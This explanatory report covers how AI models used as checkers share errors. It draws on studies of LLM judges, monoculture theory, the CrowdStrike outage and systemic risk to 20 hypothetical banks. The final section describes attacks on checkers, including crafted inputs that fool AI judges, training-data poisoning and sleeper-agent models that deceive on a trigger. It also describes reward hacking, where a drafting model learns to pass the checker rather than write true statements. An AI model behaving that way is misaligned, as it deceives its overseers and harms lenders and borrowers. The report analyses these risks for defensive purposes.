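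However, the way the researchers set the right answers favoured the panel. Each listing came with a label from the program that generated it. Experts decided the 1,416 cases in which the panel's majority contradicted that label, and the researchers accepted the majority's verdict as correct in the other 11,310. Any judge that disagreed with the majority in one of those 11,310 cases was therefore marked wrong. An expert who reviewed 400 of the accepted cases overturned 12, but none of the 100 on which all the judges had agreed.

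Mixing models works best when they are about equally good. Chen tested all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models. On average, a trio's majority vote was less accurate than its best member, by 10 percentage points on a hard test and 2 points on an easier one. The two weaker models often outvoted the strong one. When the models were similarly accurate, a mixed panel beat repeated answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on the hard test. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. On mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

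Choosing a panel's members carefully can also help. In the study of 32 judges, the researchers started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. This made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate and the replacements ranked 15th or lower, so the gain came from removing strong models that duplicated each other. To use this method, a bank would need a set of cases with known answers.

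### Where shared errors come from

Models share some errors because the questions are hard. To test how much this explains, Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed on it, then shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so most of it did not come from items that people find hard. The models must have something else in common, and there are four main candidates.

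**Shared training data.** Most large models learn from much of the same public text, so they may pick up the same falsehoods and miss the same facts. This could explain why the three most correlated pairs among Kohli's judges each combined models from two developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But none of these studies trained models on different data to see whether their errors diverged. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It offers shared data as one possible reason but does not test it. Those correlations are also hard to interpret because the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who say 50% every time would therefore have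 perfectly correlated errors, even if they arrived at that number in different ways.

Developers often build several products on one underlying model, and models related in this way tend to make the same mistakes. On Helm, a Llama model that can process images and the text-only Llama model it builds on gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both missed. In the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues found that this rate was 7.6 percentage points higher for two models with the same basic architecture and 6.6 points higher for two from the same company, after allowing for other factors such as accuracy. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither still gave the same answer about 40% of the time when both were wrong, so sharing an architecture or company explains only part of the overlap.

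A product's name also does not always show whether its model is related to another company's. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

**Training on other models' outputs.** This is the only one of the four that researchers have tested in an experiment. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then used the same three large models to judge the results. In most combinations, a judge favoured the model trained on its own answers. The effect was strongest between GPT-4o and Gemini, where it averaged 28% for one of the smaller models. A score of that size would arise if a judge gave the model trained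 on its answers 64% of the wins and the other judge gave that same model only 36%. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the effect was close to zero. The bias grew with the share of the training data that the judge had written, and it was strongest on subjective questions. At the bank, it would be more likely to affect a verdict on whether the owner's plans are realistic than one on last year's revenue. The experiment measured preferences rather than shared factual mistakes, so it is less useful for explaining why two models misread the same table.

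**Training with the same judge.** Developers also train models to produce answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. If two developers use the same judge to rate answers, both of their models could learn whatever that judge wrongly rewards, such as a confident summary that leaves out an awkward detail. A checker trained to imitate the same judge would then pass those answers. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the other causes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists training on human feedback as a possible cause but does not test it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a single model's answers vary less after such training, but that does not show that different models become more alike.

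### From test questions to a bank's files

None of these studies measured how often a checker that has the documents misses errors in another model's credit assessment. Multiple-choice results could overstate or understate this rate. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gives one reason for caution. Ali looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended on a single small model. A letter preference can't explain Kohli's results on the sentence pairs, because those judges answered in words.

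Multiple choice can also hide shared failures. Chen put the same 79 graduate-level science questions to a large pool of models with and without the answer options. With the options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model, but without them, every model failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%). In a large pool, some model will usually pick the right option by luck, but lucky guesses are much less likely when models have to write the answer. A panel of five language models graded the free-text answers, so errors shared by the graders could have affected the count.

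Newer models still share failures on problems that a program can grade. Chen's pool of 67 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than the models Kohli or Goel and colleagues used. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), and in a smaller test, all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 hard programming problems.

Model judges also have difficulty with longer texts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how language models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. On the written judgment, the models scored below 40% on average for substance, and another model's marks differed substantially from human examiners' marks. This shows that the judge was unreliable, but not that it made the same errors as the models it graded.

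*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) provides clearer evidence of shared error. Zerhoudi had six models from four families answer 60 opinion questions as if they were people from 12 countries, then compared the results with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. If they had been equally accurate and fully independent, that share would have been about 17%. Much of the shared error was the same in every country. Zerhoudi estimated this common part from real answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five, which reduced the average error there from 19 to 13 percentage points. The error this removed had not shown up as disagreement among the models.

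The closest test to a bank's work comes from the payments company Visa. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to describe five levels of merchant risk and explain which types of business belong in each. The models then scored one another's explanations, and their own, from 0 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 points higher than the other models did on average, and Grok 4 scored its own 0.71 points higher. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored their own about 0.3 points lower. Hiding which model wrote each explanation shrank these gaps by about a quarter but did not reverse them.

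When 26 payments experts scored the same explanations, the models' scores averaged 0.46 points higher than theirs. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were the closest to the experts. They had seemed too hard on themselves because they were compared with the other models' average, which was too generous. If a bank passed every explanation that such judges scored at 8 or above, its own experts would give some of them only about 7.5. However, each model wrote only one set of five explanations, and the study measured how generous the judges were rather than how often they missed the same factual error.

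## How one faulty check can affect many firms

If 20 banks replace their separate checkers with an equally reliable shared one, no bank's own risk rises and the average number of failures stays the same, but the failures now happen at the same time.

### Twenty banks and one new kind of borrower

Suppose shops that sell only through an online marketplace start applying for loans at 20 banks. Their accounts include sales that customers later send back, so their revenue looks higher than it is. At each bank, the checker has a 5% chance of missing this and passing inflated assessments of the shops. On average, the check fails at one bank (20 × 0.05), whether the banks use separate checkers or the same one. But many checks are much more likely to fail together if the banks share a checker.

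| Checkers | Average number of failures | Chance of no failures | Chance of ten or more failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 independent checkers | 1 | 36% | about 1 in 90 million |
| Five independent vendors, each serving four banks | 1 | 77% | about 0.12% |
| One shared checker | 1 | 95% | 5% |

With five vendors, at least three must fail for ten banks to be affected, because two vendors serve only eight. The chance that exactly three fail is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², where 10 is the number of ways to choose them. Adding the chances that four or five fail gives a total of 0.12%.

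Sharing a checker also has an advantage. A shop that no bank should lend to can apply to all 20. If the banks' checkers are independent, the shop has a 64% chance of getting past at least one, compared with 5% if they are all the same. A shared checker will therefore usually have a better record than independent checkers until it fails.

However, ten failures can do more than ten times as much damage as one. If one bank has to stop lending, its customers can go elsewhere, but that is much harder if half the banks stop. For example, damage might grow with the square of the number of failures. If a single failure did 1 unit of damage, the average damage would then be about 2 units with independent checkers, 5 with five vendors and 20 with a shared checker.

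A better shared checker might not solve this. If it failed only 1% of the time, the average number of failures would fall from 1 to 0.2, but the chance of ten or more would still be 1%, over eight times as high as with the five less reliable vendors. A supervisor worried about the whole system might therefore prefer the five vendors, even though each bank would sensibly choose the better checker.

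Adding more banks doesn't reduce the risk from a shared checker either. In the bank example, the share of independent checkers that fail settles near 5% as the number of banks grows, but with one shared checker there is always a 5% chance that every bank is affected. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives a similar result for AI agents built on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies adapt to particular tasks. It finds that the shared model keeps expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, above a fixed minimum however many agents there are.

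### Where firms share a weakness

The five vendors in the table are independent, but real vendors may not be. Suppose all five build their checkers on the same foundation model, and errors in that model account for half of the 5% failure rate. The chance of ten or more failures rises from 0.12% to about 2.5%, even though the banks still see five different suppliers.

Evidence on the foundation models that banks use is incomplete. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the Bank of England's fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority. It found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones with the most at stake, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The figure does not show how many firms share a supplier, since two firms that both use third-party AI may have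 different suppliers.

The AI models of thousands of companies trace back to a very small number of providers, according to *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board. The report cites an estimate, taken from a blog post, that ChatGPT has over 60% of generative AI subscriptions. That estimate isn't specific to finance, so between that and its source, it is a poor guide to what banks use for credit checks.

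According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, European Central Bank research of 18 November 2026 found that firms using the same technology could face shared risks even when they used it for different tasks. Stronger models also tended to make similar mistakes in the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), where two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

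The market for finished products is also concentrated among a few vendors. Cecchetti and colleagues report that the top four providers of financial risk management systems have more than 50% of the market, and the top three providers of financial reporting and analytics software have more than 60%. These figures come from a commercial market tracker and cover software of all kinds. There seem to be no comparable figures for AI checkers.

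A bank that builds its own checker doesn't depend on an outside vendor for it, but may still run it on a rented cloud. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes the infrastructure behind foundation models as even more concentrated than the supply of the models themselves. A cloud outage would stop the checkers rather than make them give wrong results, so banks would notice it immediately. The number of banks whose checks would stop depends on both the cloud company's market share and which banks have a working backup.

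Shared training data and shared tests are harder to see. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) notes that even firms that build their own models may train them on data from outside aggregators. If those data contain few marketplace shops, checkers from unrelated developers could all misread such shops. A common test set with no marketplace shops would hide the problem, because every checker would pass it. Bank of Singapore avoids this weakness by using its own set of 1,000 questions, but little public information exists on how many banks test their models on the same cases. Developers also rarely disclose exactly what they trained a model on.

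Vendors can also change a model after a bank has tested it. If they do so without notice, the bank's validation results apply to a product it no longer uses, and every other customer may be in the same position. There are no data on how often this happens. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, around half of the firms said they had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, which makes them less likely to spot a change.

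*The AI Resilience Gap* argues that individual firms cannot see these shared dependencies. A bank can ask its own vendor which foundation model and cloud it uses, but to spot an overlap it would also need to know what other banks' vendors use.

### The theory of monoculture

Model monoculture means that many firms rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can make decisions worse even without such a shock.

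In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate and gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. They also intend the model to apply to lending, where banks compete for the best borrowers.

Suppose two firms hire in turn from the same candidates, and each can either rank them itself or use a shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, whichever firm hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If they rank the candidates independently, they will sometimes disagree about who is best, and then each gets its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that in such cases a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. They also assume that a firm does better when its competitor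 ranks less accurately. They prove that under these assumptions, for any accuracy of the firms' own rankings, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever the other did, but that leaves both worse off than if neither had used it.

The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm's. The algorithm's first choice is worth 73.6 on average and a firm's own is worth 71.4, so both firms adopt the algorithm. Their two hires are then worth 123.6 in total on average, compared with 124.1 if both had ranked the candidates themselves. *Price of Anarchy of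 Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) asked whether this kind of problem can arise when firms share only parts of an algorithm. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with the same training data or foundation model tend to fail the same people. They measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and 3% are wrongly rejected by both, the measure is 3, because independent failures would give 1%.

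One of their tests used 1,000 German credit records to train two models, one to predict whether a loan was good or bad and the other to predict whether the amount was above 2,000. The researchers trained the models either on the same records or on different records from the collection. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, but their error rates were nearly identical to those of models trained on different records, so a bank that compared only accuracy would have missed the difference.

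The results for foundation models were mixed. On photographs, models built on a shared foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On text, training only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged foundation model produced more shared failures than retraining the whole model. Two vendors that use the same foundation model may therefore share fewer errors than one might expect, if each has retrained it heavily. But the models tested were much smaller than the ones banks now use as checkers.

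### Applicants whom every firm rejects

A shared checker can also make the opposite mistake and turn down good borrowers at every lender that uses it. Kim and colleagues studied this kind of shared rejection using their language models' ratings of CVs. They simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants received no interview. If every firm had used the same model, the figure would have been 75%, because they would all have interviewed the same quarter.

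Choosing models from one company, or the latest model from each of five companies, excluded somewhat more applicants than choosing at random. Some of those excluded may have been unsuitable, so the 20% may include correct rejections. The figure still means that an applicant who fails at one firm has a much smaller chance elsewhere than the number of firms would suggest.

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, make the best case that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. They assume that firms fill a fixed number of jobs, so the choice of algorithms doesn't change how many people are left without one. When all firms share one algorithm, applicants who score well get offers from every firm and can choose their favourite. When firms judge independently, successful applicants get fewer offers and more often settle for a firm they like less.

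Firms are worse off when they share an algorithm. If many firms judge independently, a strong applicant will almost certainly impress at least one of them, so together the firms hire nearly all the best people even if each firm's judgement is poor, provided extreme errors are rare. A shared algorithm gives each applicant only one chance, so some strong applicants lose out to weaker ones.

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with 60 applicants and firms that could each hire one person. As predicted, applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all firms used the same model. Among the arrangements with language models, firms made the weakest hires with a single randomly chosen model and the best with the latest models. The latest models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

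Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also doubt that monoculture leads to more people being rejected everywhere. Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 theory, now concludes with Hedden that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed.

These arguments are weaker for bank loans. A bank does not have a fixed number of loans to make. If a shared checker rejects every shop with unusual accounts, banks can buy government bonds instead, and fewer businesses get credit. The matching models also describe who gets a limited number of places, while the danger to the banks comes from bad loans that they all approve.

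### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

An automated check at the security company CrowdStrike missed a fault in an update that went to many firms at once. On 19 July 2024, the update sent more than 8 million Windows computers into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The Bank of England mentions the incident as a cause of temporary outages in important banking and payment services.

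CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company released new program code in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the release of detection rules, which the existing code uses to identify signs of an attack.

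CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February 2024, when the company introduced a new type of rule to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The company's automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard (which accepts any value) in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read the missing input. The first four rules sent to customers, in March and April, also had wildcards there and worked well.

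On 19 July, CrowdStrike prepared two more rules, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input. An automated program called the Content Validator compared the rules with the definition, which listed 21 inputs, and so approved the faulty rule. The tool that engineers used to write the rules relied on the same definition, so it would not have warned them either.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that the company released the rules because of the March stress test, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and the success of the earlier rules. But neither the stress test nor the earlier rules had ever used the 21st input, and the validator did not check that it existed.

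The update went out at 04:09 UTC. On customers' computers, the software looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. A simple check on the length of the list would have prevented this. Staying a version or two behind didn't protect customers whose version was from February or later, because those versions received the update too.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many computers kept crashing before they could download the corrected file, and staff had to repair them by hand. More than 97% of the company's Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

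The company then made the software count the inputs, stopped it from reading past the end of the list and corrected the validator. It began testing every field with specific values and running each new rule in the real software before release. It also started releasing rules in stages, let customers control when to install them and hired two outside firms to review its code.

### What carries over to AI checkers

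The Content Validator was an ordinary program that followed fixed rules, so its failure isn't evidence of how often language models make mistakes, but the way the mistake got through is still relevant. The validator checked the rule against a wrong definition, much as a bank's checker might approve a statement because it matches an incorrect document. The company also gained confidence from a run of successful updates, none of which had tested the broken part. Twenty banks could similarly get good results from a shared checker for years without learning how it handles marketplace shops.

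Releasing updates in stages would help less with faulty AI checkers than with crashes. A crash is obvious within minutes, but a checker that has become too generous keeps producing normal-looking verdicts, and the first unusual defaults may take a year to appear. By then, a vendor could have moved every bank to the new version. The vendor or the banks would need to test each version during the staged release on loan files with known answers, including unusual files, to catch the problem.

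Errors in lending are also harder to undo. CrowdStrike could replace the faulty file, and a repaired computer worked as it had before, but a bank that replaces a faulty checker still has the loans that the checker approved. It would have to review them all while competing for experienced reviewers with every other bank that had the same problem.

In other ways, the comparison overstates the danger of AI checkers. The faulty rule crashed computers in the same way everywhere, but banks that share a language model may give it different instructions and documents, set different pass marks and have people review different cases. Some of the 20 banks would probably catch the inflated revenue even if they all used the same model. The 5% chance that every check fails is therefore the extreme case, and the risk for a real group of banks with a common supplier would fall between that and the risk if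 their checks were fully independent.

### From a shared error to financial instability

A mistake at many banks becomes a systemic risk only if it also threatens their ability to provide services. Cecchetti and colleagues start with five known sources of systemic risk and ask which features of AI could make each one worse. The right-hand column below applies these sources to the 20 banks.

| Source of systemic risk | What it means | How a shared checker could contribute |
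| --- | --- | --- |
| Liquidity mismatch and information sensitivity | Banks fund long-term loans with deposits that people can withdraw at any time, and people may suddenly doubt assets they thought were safe | Depositors hear that the checker failed but not which banks have the bad loans, so they withdraw money from several |
| Common exposure | Many institutions face the same risk | All 20 banks hold overrated loans to the same kind of shop |
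| Interconnectedness | Trouble at one institution spreads to others through a network of exposures | Banks that made no bad loans lose money they had lent to banks that did |
| Lack of substitutability | A critical service has very few suppliers | Banks switch off the checker and don't have enough staff to review loans by hand |
| Leverage and procyclicality | Borrowed money magnifies losses, and falling prices and lending reinforce each other | Losses use up capital, so banks lend less, which hurts other borrowers |

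Because banks are leveraged, an error in one part of a loan book can have a large effect on a bank's capital. A bank with €5 of capital for every €100 of loans would lose 40% of its capital if 2% of the loans became worthless.

The committee's report lists 11 existing features of AI and links each to the sources of systemic risk it could worsen. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems could worsen all five sources, while concentration among providers and model uniformity could each worsen four. Banks with uniform models may react alike to news, and they may also all react abruptly if they discover that the models are malfunctioning.

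Overreliance can make this worse, because banks that come to trust a checker in good times may reduce human review or use it for tasks it was never tested on. The shared checker in the example is especially likely to gain such trust because it has a 95% chance of causing no trouble. Cecchetti and colleagues also cite research finding that people who see an error lose trust faster in an algorithm than in a person. Banks could therefore go from relying on the checker too much to abandoning it all at once.

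The framework lists links that the authors judge plausible. They do not estimate how strong any link is, and they warn that a feature linked to two sources could be more dangerous than one linked to four. In a shorter policy note with the same title, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) single out five features: concentration, uniformity, monitoring difficulties, overreliance and speed.

The Bank of England describes a more specific scenario for credit models. Many firms build their models with the same open-source components or data libraries, which contain an error nobody has noticed. The firms underestimate certain risks, so they charge too little for some loans and lend too much to the wrong borrowers. When the borrowers default, several important banks lose money at the same time. The banks then cut lending to the wider economy, or people lose confidence in the financial system.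 The Bank compares this with the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders and investors collectively mispriced risk.

Open-source models could reduce dependence on a few large providers, as the Bank also recognises, but they would not solve this problem if everyone used the same ones. The 2008 comparison supports the step from mispriced loans to a crisis, but it is not evidence that AI models will cause the mispricing. In April 2025, the Bank considered AI use in credit risk management to be at an early stage overall, although some firms were already using it in various parts of the lending process.

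Supervisors could also miss a shared weakness as it builds. Traditional stress tests use data on how much banks owe one another. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, such data do not capture well the risk that one flawed model or corrupt data update makes many institutions fail at once. Two banks that have never lent to each other would look unconnected in those data, even if the same checker approved all their loans.

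## How attackers can exploit a widely shared checker

In the 20-bank example, the shared checker failed by accident. People who would profit from a failure can also search for one, and they have more to gain from finding it when many firms use the same checker.

### What a weakness is worth

Suppose a gang wants to take out loans that it will never repay. It would have to spend €200,000 on staff and failed attempts to learn how to falsify accounts so that a particular checker passes them. It could then gain €30,000 from each bank that uses the checker. If only one bank did, the gang would lose €170,000, so it would have no reason to try. It would make a profit only if at least seven banks used the checker.

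| Checkers at the 20 banks | Banks exposed to one weakness | Gain from one weakness | Result after the €200,000 search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different one at each bank | 1 | €30,000 | €170,000 loss |
| Five vendors, each serving four banks | 4 | €120,000 | €80,000 loss |
| Two vendors, each serving ten banks | 10 | €300,000 | €100,000 profit |
| One shared checker | 20 | €600,000 | €400,000 profit |

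If the banks use five vendors, the gang can't make up its losses by attacking more vendors, because each new search costs €200,000 and brings in only €120,000. All five checkers have weaknesses, but nobody has a reason to look for them. Sharing a checker made accidental failures happen together without changing their average number, but when there is an attacker, sharing can also raise the average, in this example from no banks to all 20.

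Real attackers can't be sure that a search will find a weakness. If only half of the gang's searches did, each weakness would cost an average of €400,000, and the gang would need 14 banks with the same checker.

Using different checkers raises the attacker's costs only if an attack that works on one fails on the others. The Financial Stability Board mentions transferability, meaning that an input that deceives one model may also deceive another. If the gang could adapt its first discovery to each of the other four vendors for €50,000, it would spend €400,000 in total and take in €600,000. If each adaptation cost €100,000, it would only break even. Two checkers that make similar mistakes are therefore cheaper to attack than two that make different ones, even if they come from different companies.

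AI is also likely to make the search cheaper. The Financial Stability Board says AI allows people without specialised skills to carry out complex attacks and shortens the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it. The European Systemic Risk Board warned in July that the most advanced models may increase the speed, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks (Roux, 2026, *Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns*). These warnings concern attacks in general, not those on AI checkers. But if the cost of the gang's search fell to €100,000, it could make a profit from four banks, and each of the five vendors would become worth attacking.

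### Where an attacker can act

Both of the example bank's models read documents that the borrower supplies. If those documents are false, both models can be wrong at once even if neither is faulty. An attacker can also craft input that misleads an AI judge into approving work it should reject.

An attacker can also act earlier, by tampering with the data a model learns from. The Financial Stability Board describes "poisoning", in which someone adds biased or incorrect data that gradually makes a model worse. Agents face a similar threat because false entries in the information stores they consult while they work can influence them over time. If several vendors buy training data from the same supplier, one poisoned dataset could weaken all their checkers.

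Testing may not reveal such tampering. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes an experiment with a "sleeper agent", a model that usually behaves as expected but gives deceptive answers when it receives special instructions. A bank that tested such a checker on old loan files would probably find nothing wrong.

Attackers could also break into the vendor and change the checker for every customer at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update reached its customers. Banks might not suspect the change, because they may already be used to unannounced updates.

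Finally, under AI-in-the-loop oversight, staff look more closely at what the AI flags, so an attacker who gets past the checker may never have to deceive a person. False alarms can also hide a real alert. Suppose a checker flags 300 sound loan files and five fraudulent ones each month. Reviewers would have to dismiss 60 false alarms for each fraud, and they could easily dismiss the fraud too. Danielsson and Uthemann expect supervisors who try to monitor the whole financial system to have the same problem, because most of their alerts would be false.

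The Financial Stability Board recommends several layers of defence, so that the others still work if one fails. It warns that advanced AI can sometimes defeat particular layers, such as detection. If a bank runs several of its layers on the same model, an attacker could use one weakness in that model to get past all of them.

### Gaming a checker without breaking in

Some people can exploit a checker without forging a document or breaking into a computer system. Suppose a checker favours shops that pay their suppliers early, because only 2% of them have defaulted, compared with 8% of other shops. Some of the riskier shops learn this, and 300 of them start paying early just before they apply, joining 600 that have always done so. If the newcomers are still as risky as before, 36 of the 900 will default (2% of 600 plus 8% of 300). That is 4%, twice the rate the bank expects.

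This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A shared checker makes the problem worse because a shop needs to learn only one trick to satisfy 20 banks, and a consultant can sell the same advice to hundreds of shops. If the banks' checkers tested different things, each shop would have to change much more of its behaviour to satisfy them all.

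The result isn't always harmful. If a checker favours shops with three months of cash in reserve and more shops start to save that much, those shops become safer borrowers. It is harmful when a shop can make itself look like a safe borrower without becoming one.

Traders can exploit predictable systems too. If many firms' risk checks require them to sell after a certain fall in price, a trader who knows this can sell first and buy back more cheaply. Some traders make supply or demand look larger than it is by placing orders they intend to cancel, which is called spoofing. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that anyone who knows market stress is coming can profit from it, and that some market participants have deliberately created it.

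They argue more broadly that firms and their staff will use AI to get round rules. They expect the most common malicious use of AI in finance to come from employees who are careful to stay within the law, even when their actions harm their own employer. They reason that no rulebook can cover every situation, and that financial firms have the money and the motive to look for gaps, which AI is particularly good at finding. Misconduct is also hard to prove, because nobody can measure risk directly and a large loss may just be bad luck. The authorities have to watch the whole system, but a single weakness may be enough to cause instability.

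One example is EURISKO, an AI program from the 1980s that beat all its human opponents at a naval wargame. It sank its own slowest ships so that the rest of its fleet could manoeuvre. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories, but stopped it only by telling its creator to stay away.

A loan officer at the example bank whose bonus depends on the number of loans could similarly learn which drafts get through the checker. The drafting model could learn this too. If the bank trains it on drafts that the checker passed, it may become better at writing statements that pass than true ones. This would be reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a shortcut to a high score without achieving the intended goal.

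Danielsson and Uthemann rely on theory and individual examples, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. But they give banks a reason to think about their own staff and customers as well as criminals.

### What past incidents show

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to claim falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost more than $136 billion in value within seconds, according to *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015). Prices returned to roughly their earlier level after about five minutes (Associated Press, 2013).

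People, rather than computers, may have started the selling after the tweet. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune (2013) that high-frequency trading firms did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds, so Hunsader thought people had made the first trades and algorithms had then joined the selling. By his count, 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. Nobody knows the exact cause, because trading firms keep their algorithms secret.

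The incident shows that one false message from a trusted source can move a market in which many firms trade automatically. It did not involve defeating an AI checker, but a checker might not have helped. Twitter users repeated the message 4,000 times in less than five minutes, so a system that searched for confirmation could have found thousands of copies of the false report.

A more recent attack did involve a company's own AI. On 29 October 2026, thieves took an estimated $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to its *Security Incident Update*. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's investigation found the attackers had spent five months gaining access to employees' computers. On 20 October, they used one of those computers and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two other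 employees. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to carry out the theft. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied it.

The Binance theft shows that attackers can use a trusted internal AI tool to reach other parts of a firm. However, neither Binance's findings nor the press coverage describes an AI checker that approved something false, and only one company lost control of its systems. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. A bank's AI checker could pose a similar risk if the bank gives it access to many customers' files or the power to release payments.

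*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that someone in China probably hacked South Korean banks using two AI tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and an agent developed in China. There is no report that the tools defeated an AI checker in these attacks.

No publicly known attack has defeated the same AI checker at several firms. This is only mildly reassuring, because few banks let AI checkers approve anything without a human, so attackers have had few chances. A successful attack could also go unnoticed, because a fraudulent loan may look like any other bad loan, and hardly any banks review complete records of what their generative models do.

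### When sharing helps the defence

A shared checker can also make attacks easier to detect. One bank that receives a strange application may dismiss it as a one-off, but a vendor that serves 20 banks may see the same pattern 20 times and can then repair the checker for all of them. The vendor can also afford better security, since a team that costs €1 million a year would cost each bank €50,000.

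Repairing the checker everywhere can make the attack unprofitable. Suppose the gang approaches the 20 banks one at a time, and after each success there is a 20% chance that the vendor notices and repairs the checker at every bank. The gang will then succeed at an average of 4.9 banks, which is (1 − 0.8²⁰) ÷ 0.2, and take about €148,000, less than the €200,000 it spent on the search. If the chance of a repair is only 10%, the gang will succeed at 8.8 banks on average and make a profit of about €64,000. It breaks even when the chance is about 14%. But if it can exploit all 20 banks before the vendor notices, its profit is still €400,000.

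Sharing a checker can be safer than using separate ones when weaknesses are cheap to find. If a search cost only €20,000, the gang could profit at every bank even if each had its own checker. Assuming the banks lose what the gang gains, they would lose €600,000 in total with separate checkers, but an average of €148,000 with a shared checker that had a 20% chance of being repaired after each success. But this advantage depends on repairs making the next weakness harder to find. If the gang could find another just as easily each time, the fifth would take the banks' average losses past €600,000.

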